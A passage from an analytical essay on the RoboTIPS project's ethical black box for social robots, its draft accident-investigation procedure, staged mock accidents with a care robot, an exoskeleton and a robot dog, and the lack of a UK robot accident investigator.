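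Choosing what the recorder stores is a decision about privacy, so the team was wrong to leave it for later. Investigators might learn most of what they need from an entry showing that the robot had detected a person lying on the floor, without a photograph. Residents and families would probably have raised the issue of privacy early if the team had asked them.

### Whether the solution came first

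In her post for bidt, Jirotka writes that RRI involves society from the point where an innovation is "first conceived". By that standard, RoboTIPS involved society in the recorder late. She and Winfield had published the proposal for it 20 months before the project began, and six months into the project Winfield was saying that the law should require every robot to carry one. That left developers and users little chance to choose an alternative, such as legally requiring manufacturers to hand over the logs they already keep.

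In the team's defence, its interest in RRI predated the grant. Jirotka had worked on RRI since 2011, and the 2017 proposal cites the Rome Declaration and a pamphlet on why public engagement should begin earlier in research. Care robots were not yet common in homes, so the proposal came early in their development. People may also find it easier to criticise a definite proposal than to start from nothing, and most decisions about what data the recorder would store and who could read it were still open.

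This is a good defence of the team's anticipation but a weaker one of its engagement. The team cited a pamphlet on consulting the public, but its later papers do not report any consultation before 2017. Engagement could still have shaped the contents of the log and the rules for access. The draft leaves most of the contents optional and has no rules for access.

### Adoption by 2026

No manufacturer or standards body appears to have adopted the recorder by late 2026. RoboTIPS presented the recorders it had built and a tool for visualising their logs at its closing event in June 2024, but it reported no adoption there or in its news up to March 2025. Tribonix came closest to adopting the recorder. Its founders lent the project an exoskeleton, a wearable device that supports the body during heavy work, and helped plan a staged accident with it in February 2024. The team logged data from the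 exoskeleton, but Winfield does not report that Tribonix fitted recorders to its products.

Winfield has had more success with a related standard. According to UWE Bristol's *Responsible robots*, he led the development of IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The working group set out to define testable levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators. The standard shares the recorder's purpose but is separate from the draft, and its publication did not commit any company to fitting an ethical black box.

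## How the framework was applied to accident investigation

The recorder is of little use without people who know how to investigate an accident. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues published a draft procedure for investigating accidents with social robots. They had few records of such accidents to draw on. A search of American workplace-safety records back to 1984 found 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal, but these were industrial accidents. The team learned only from press reports that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall.

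### The draft procedure of 2020

Most of the procedure comes from aviation and healthcare, the specialities of one of its authors, Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham. Investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. They look for causes across the whole organisation. The paper borrows the "Swiss cheese" model, in which safety depends on several layers of defence, such as alarms, training and management decisions. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

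The procedure also keeps learning from accidents separate from assigning blame. In aviation, information from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish a pilot or sue an airline. Many airlines follow the same rule internally because staff are more likely to admit mistakes if their managers cannot use the admission against them.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the project's promise of new modes of accountability and new concepts of liability. A family may want compensation as well as an explanation, and the 2020 paper does not settle whether a court could use the robot's log. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing the causes of harm in systems of several autonomous agents, builds on the ethical black box but would use one certified record both for blame-free analysis and as evidence for courts and insurers. Engineers may explain a log less freely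 if they expect their explanation to be used in court, even though sharing the log does not make it less accurate.

Winfield and colleagues would normally expect an investigation team to have five members:

- an independent lead investigator with experience of accidents;
- an independent expert on human-robot interaction;
- an independent expert on robot hardware and software;
- a senior manager from the place where the accident happened;
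- a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer.

The engineer is included because outsiders may need help to obtain or interpret the log. But the last two members work for organisations whose decisions may have contributed to the accident. It would be safer to question them as witnesses, as the project's investigators later did with a manufacturer's representative.

To find an accident's causes, the team uses why-because analysis, which Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed. Investigators first agree on the facts, including "unevents", which are things that should have happened but did not. They put the accident at the top of a graph and work downwards through its causes. They check each link and remove it if the effect would have occurred without the proposed cause.

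### Rose's two accidents

The paper tries out the procedure on a fuller version of Winfield's story about the grandmother and her care robot. In this version, the grandmother, Rose, lives in a retirement complex. She climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard, slips and falls. As in the original story, the robot fails to raise the alarm.

The log shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the flat's central hub for 24 hours, including at the time of the fall. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. Its camera and navigation sensors were also producing errors. A cleaner says she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week, as the complex requires, and the investigators conclude that this has almost certainly damaged the sensors.

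The investigators find two accidents: Rose's fall, which the robot did not cause, and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The robot failed to do so because it was too far away to hear Rose, its own sensors were damaged, and the lost connection cut it off from the sensors in the flat. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would have failed too because it sent its signal through the hub.

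The graph helps to rank these causes. Disinfectant explains why the robot's own sensors missed the fall, but even with perfect sensors the robot could not have called anyone, so the first recommendation is a backup connection through the mobile network. The next two are to report connection faults to an engineer instead of Rose and to let the hub make emergency calls directly. The fourth and fifth are more sensitive microphones and a daily reminder about the bracelet.

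The sixth and last recommendation is to advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot. This is a poor ending to a careful analysis, because the cleaner was following the complex's rule. The complex should instead change the rule and find another way to control infection. The same paper cites Madeleine Elish's idea of "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they did not fully control, and its advice to the cleaner comes close to creating one. The case also cannot test the procedure, because the same people wrote the procedure and invented the evidence.

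### Witnesses in an imagined accident

The team planned to stage accidents with real robots but worried that a realistic scene might distress the volunteers. Then the pandemic closed the laboratory. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes the video calls the team held instead in November 2020, in which 22 people each played a neighbour who finds Rose on the floor.

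Distance and the absence of a real robot made distress less likely. The team chose drawings that nobody could mistake for photographs and asked the illustrators to avoid gory injuries. It also chose drawings because animation would have taken too long and robot-simulation software could not show enough of the surroundings. The advertisement mentioned robots going wrong so that anxious people could stay away, but it did not reveal the story.

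An interviewer narrated events like a game master and adapted the story to each participant's choices. Rose's robot said only that it needed help and could not connect to the internet. Afterwards the participants had to tell the manager of the complex what they had seen.

All 22 participants tried to get medical help. All but three mentioned the robot without prompting when they described the room, and considered it when deciding what to do. Seven went back to their own imaginary flat to call for help through their own robot. Nobody showed signs of distress. A few minutes later, several participants did not recall that Rose's robot had spoken or moved towards them, even when the interviewer asked about it.

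The finding that people forgot what the robot said is the most useful one for the recorder, because a log of the robot's speech would supply the missing information. Even so, the team later made the speech field optional in its draft standard.

The other results are weaker. Participants knew the study was about robots, and the interviewer had just explained what the robot could do. Webb and colleagues suspect that some gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since only two said they would check whether Rose's door was unlocked. The interviewer also encouraged anyone who hesitated outside the door by stressing that something might have happened to her. Still pictures could not show the robot rolling back and forth beside Rose, and only two people suggested it might have hit her.

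The participants were also unlike the person they played. Sixteen were 35 or younger and all had been to university, but their character was a 70-year-old with sore knees and an unreliable memory. The study is therefore poor evidence of what an older neighbour would notice or remember. Webb and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the method worked, so they did not seek a representative sample. The method did work, in that they completed the interviews within ten days and obtained detailed testimony.

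### Staging accidents with a care robot and an exoskeleton

The team staged a pilot of Rose's accident in Bristol in April 2022. Winfield recounts that five colleagues from the robotics laboratory took the roles, and Rose became Ross because all five were men. Only the man who played Ross knew the whole story. The others came upon the scene without warning, while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, moved around. Two Oxford researchers then inspected the flat, questioned the witnesses and read the log. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident and recommended operational changes. Winfield withheld the details because the team planned to stage the accident again.

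RoboTIPS staged a mock accident investigation in July 2022 with five amateur actors and two investigators, one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that these investigators, too, identified the robot's role correctly. The project said it would soon publish a full report in an open-access journal, but none appears to have followed, so readers cannot learn what the robot's role was or how the investigators identified it.

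The events were also less independent than the team had intended. In 2020 Winkle and colleagues planned to cast a non-roboticist as the neighbour and a health professional as the paramedic, and to keep project researchers off the investigation team. The pilot did none of this, which is forgivable in a rehearsal. But Winfield (2024) says in *New paper* that Macrae led the investigation in all three of the project's mock accidents. Macrae had helped to write both the procedure and the published solution to Rose's case. The July script may have differed from that solution, but an investigator who had never seen the solution would have made the test fairer.

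The team does not report any investigation done without the log. Comparing a pair of investigators who had only testimony with a pair who also had the log would have shown how much the recorder contributed.

The third event, on 21 February 2024, is the best documented. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, Paul, who lifts boxes using a powered exoskeleton. He scuffles with a co-worker, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and carries on without a supervisor. A box drops on his face, and he says that the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands to protect himself.

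The volunteer who played Paul knew the full script and the safety arrangements. When the accident happened, the stage manager paused the action so that helpers could put him safely on the floor. The team cut the exoskeleton's power, as the script required, while he was not moving a box.

Macrae and a second investigator soon realised that they had two accidents to explain. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but they could not be confident because an unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. They were much surer about the second accident. Every reading had dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power.

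They recommended that co-workers keep a minimum distance from the wearer and that a manager's instruction to stop work be binding. They also recommended that the exoskeleton not freeze under load when its power fails, and that it warn the wearer if its muscle sensors stop working. The last recommendation came from the real fault, which the team had not written into the script.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power failure. But they also recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to the log, because a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The investigators were right about the power failure, but the log alone could not have proved it, and they should have been less confident because some of the recorder's data were already missing that day.

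The investigators also found the log hard to read and asked for a tool to display it. RoboTIPS presented one four months later but does not say whether the request prompted it. The investigators wished they had read the log before interviewing the witnesses, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. None of the published accounts of the mock accidents mentions why-because analysis, so that part of the 2020 procedure may never have been tried.

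The team originally planned to stage a driverless-car accident. In June 2023 it announced that the next case would involve bionic prostheses, but it then used the exoskeleton instead. It has not explained either change. Tribonix's willingness to lend its exoskeleton may explain the final choice, and a car accident would have been harder to stage safely. Jirotka's group was also already studying driverless cars in a separate project she led on data recorders, which the Oxford Robotics Institute's *RoAD* page describes. The team therefore did not test its procedure on driverless cars, the one kind of social robot that official accident investigators already deal with.

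### Psychological accidents

The second mock accident, in Oxford on 21 June 2023, concerned a young girl who had become addicted to her robot dog. She was not injured, but the attachment caused her stress, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team simulated only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. The investigators used the testimony and the log to determine why the dog had misbehaved.

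A virus is a relatively easy cause to find because it is a fault. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes a harder case, in which a school robot adapts to a child's requests and the child gradually comes to prefer it to people. The child may become isolated or depressed even though nothing has broken. Investigators have no moment of impact to look for in the log, and a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries may have erased the relevant weeks. Why-because analysis is also harder, because investigators would have to judge whether the child would have withdrawn from other people without the robot, and the answer may depend on events at home or school that the robot never recorded.

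For a Paris conference on safe and ethical AI in February 2025, Pericle Salvini, Winfield and Jirotka examined the use of data recorders to investigate psychological accidents. RoboTIPS also presented a poster there on the findings of its three mock investigations, only one of which, involving a robot dog, concerned psychological harm.

*On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews in which investigators told the project that witnesses tend to describe a social robot as they would a person or an animal, calling it shy, for example. A flight crew would be unlikely to call its control system aggressive. Investigators should not accept "it was shy" as an explanation of what the robot did, but they should still record it, because a witness who believed it may have acted on that belief. Salvini and colleagues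 also advise investigators not to take a robot's explanation of its own behaviour at face value.

### What RRI changed

Ordinary ethics review would have required much of the care the team took, and university committees approved both the interviews and the exoskeleton event. A committee would probably also have objected to distressing a child for an experiment. The pandemic forced the interviews online, although the team used the opportunity thoughtfully. The three questions, the separation of learning from blame and the attention to organisations had already come from aviation.

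RRI's clearest effect was to broaden what counts as an accident. Air accident investigators look into crashes and near misses, but RoboTIPS also investigated a child's unhealthy attachment to a toy. Winfield and Winkle had taken a similarly broad view of harm in their teddy-bear study, and RoboTIPS extended it to investigations. This changed what the team studied, as AREA requires.

Involving lay people had less effect on the method. The 22 interviewees helped test a method the researchers had already designed, and laboratory colleagues and students took many of the roles in the mock accidents. The published accounts mention no care-home residents or professional carers among the participants. Acting in a scenario can reveal flaws in a procedure, but it gives the actor no say in its purpose. Engagement in EPSRC's sense would have meant asking residents what they would want to know after an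 accident and who else should see the findings.

### Who would investigate a real accident

In 2020 Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch for social robots, and there still appears to be none in late 2026. An English care home could report an accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates social care, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces. Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot and argued that such regulators would need specialist branches, which neither appears to have created. If a robot toy harmed a child at home, the family could only turn to the manufacturer and rely on its goodwill, which the project had hoped to make unnecessary.

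Accident investigation is more developed for driverless cars. By 2020 the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated five accidents involving them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government appoint inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risk, without assigning blame. But according to the British Safety Council's *A visit to the transport safety research centre*, government and industry were still working out the detailed rules in 2026. The Act covers road vehicles, so it would not apply in Rose's case.

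Although RoboTIPS had no power to create an investigation branch, its members could argue for better records. Winfield and colleagues thought that recording every robot accident and near miss was even more urgent than creating a branch, because regulators would then at least know how many there were and of what kind. Winfield later lobbied for mandatory incident reporting, and in 2025 the Paris conference included this demand in its call to lawmakers. Until regulators have such figures, they will find it hard to justify specialist investigators for social robots.
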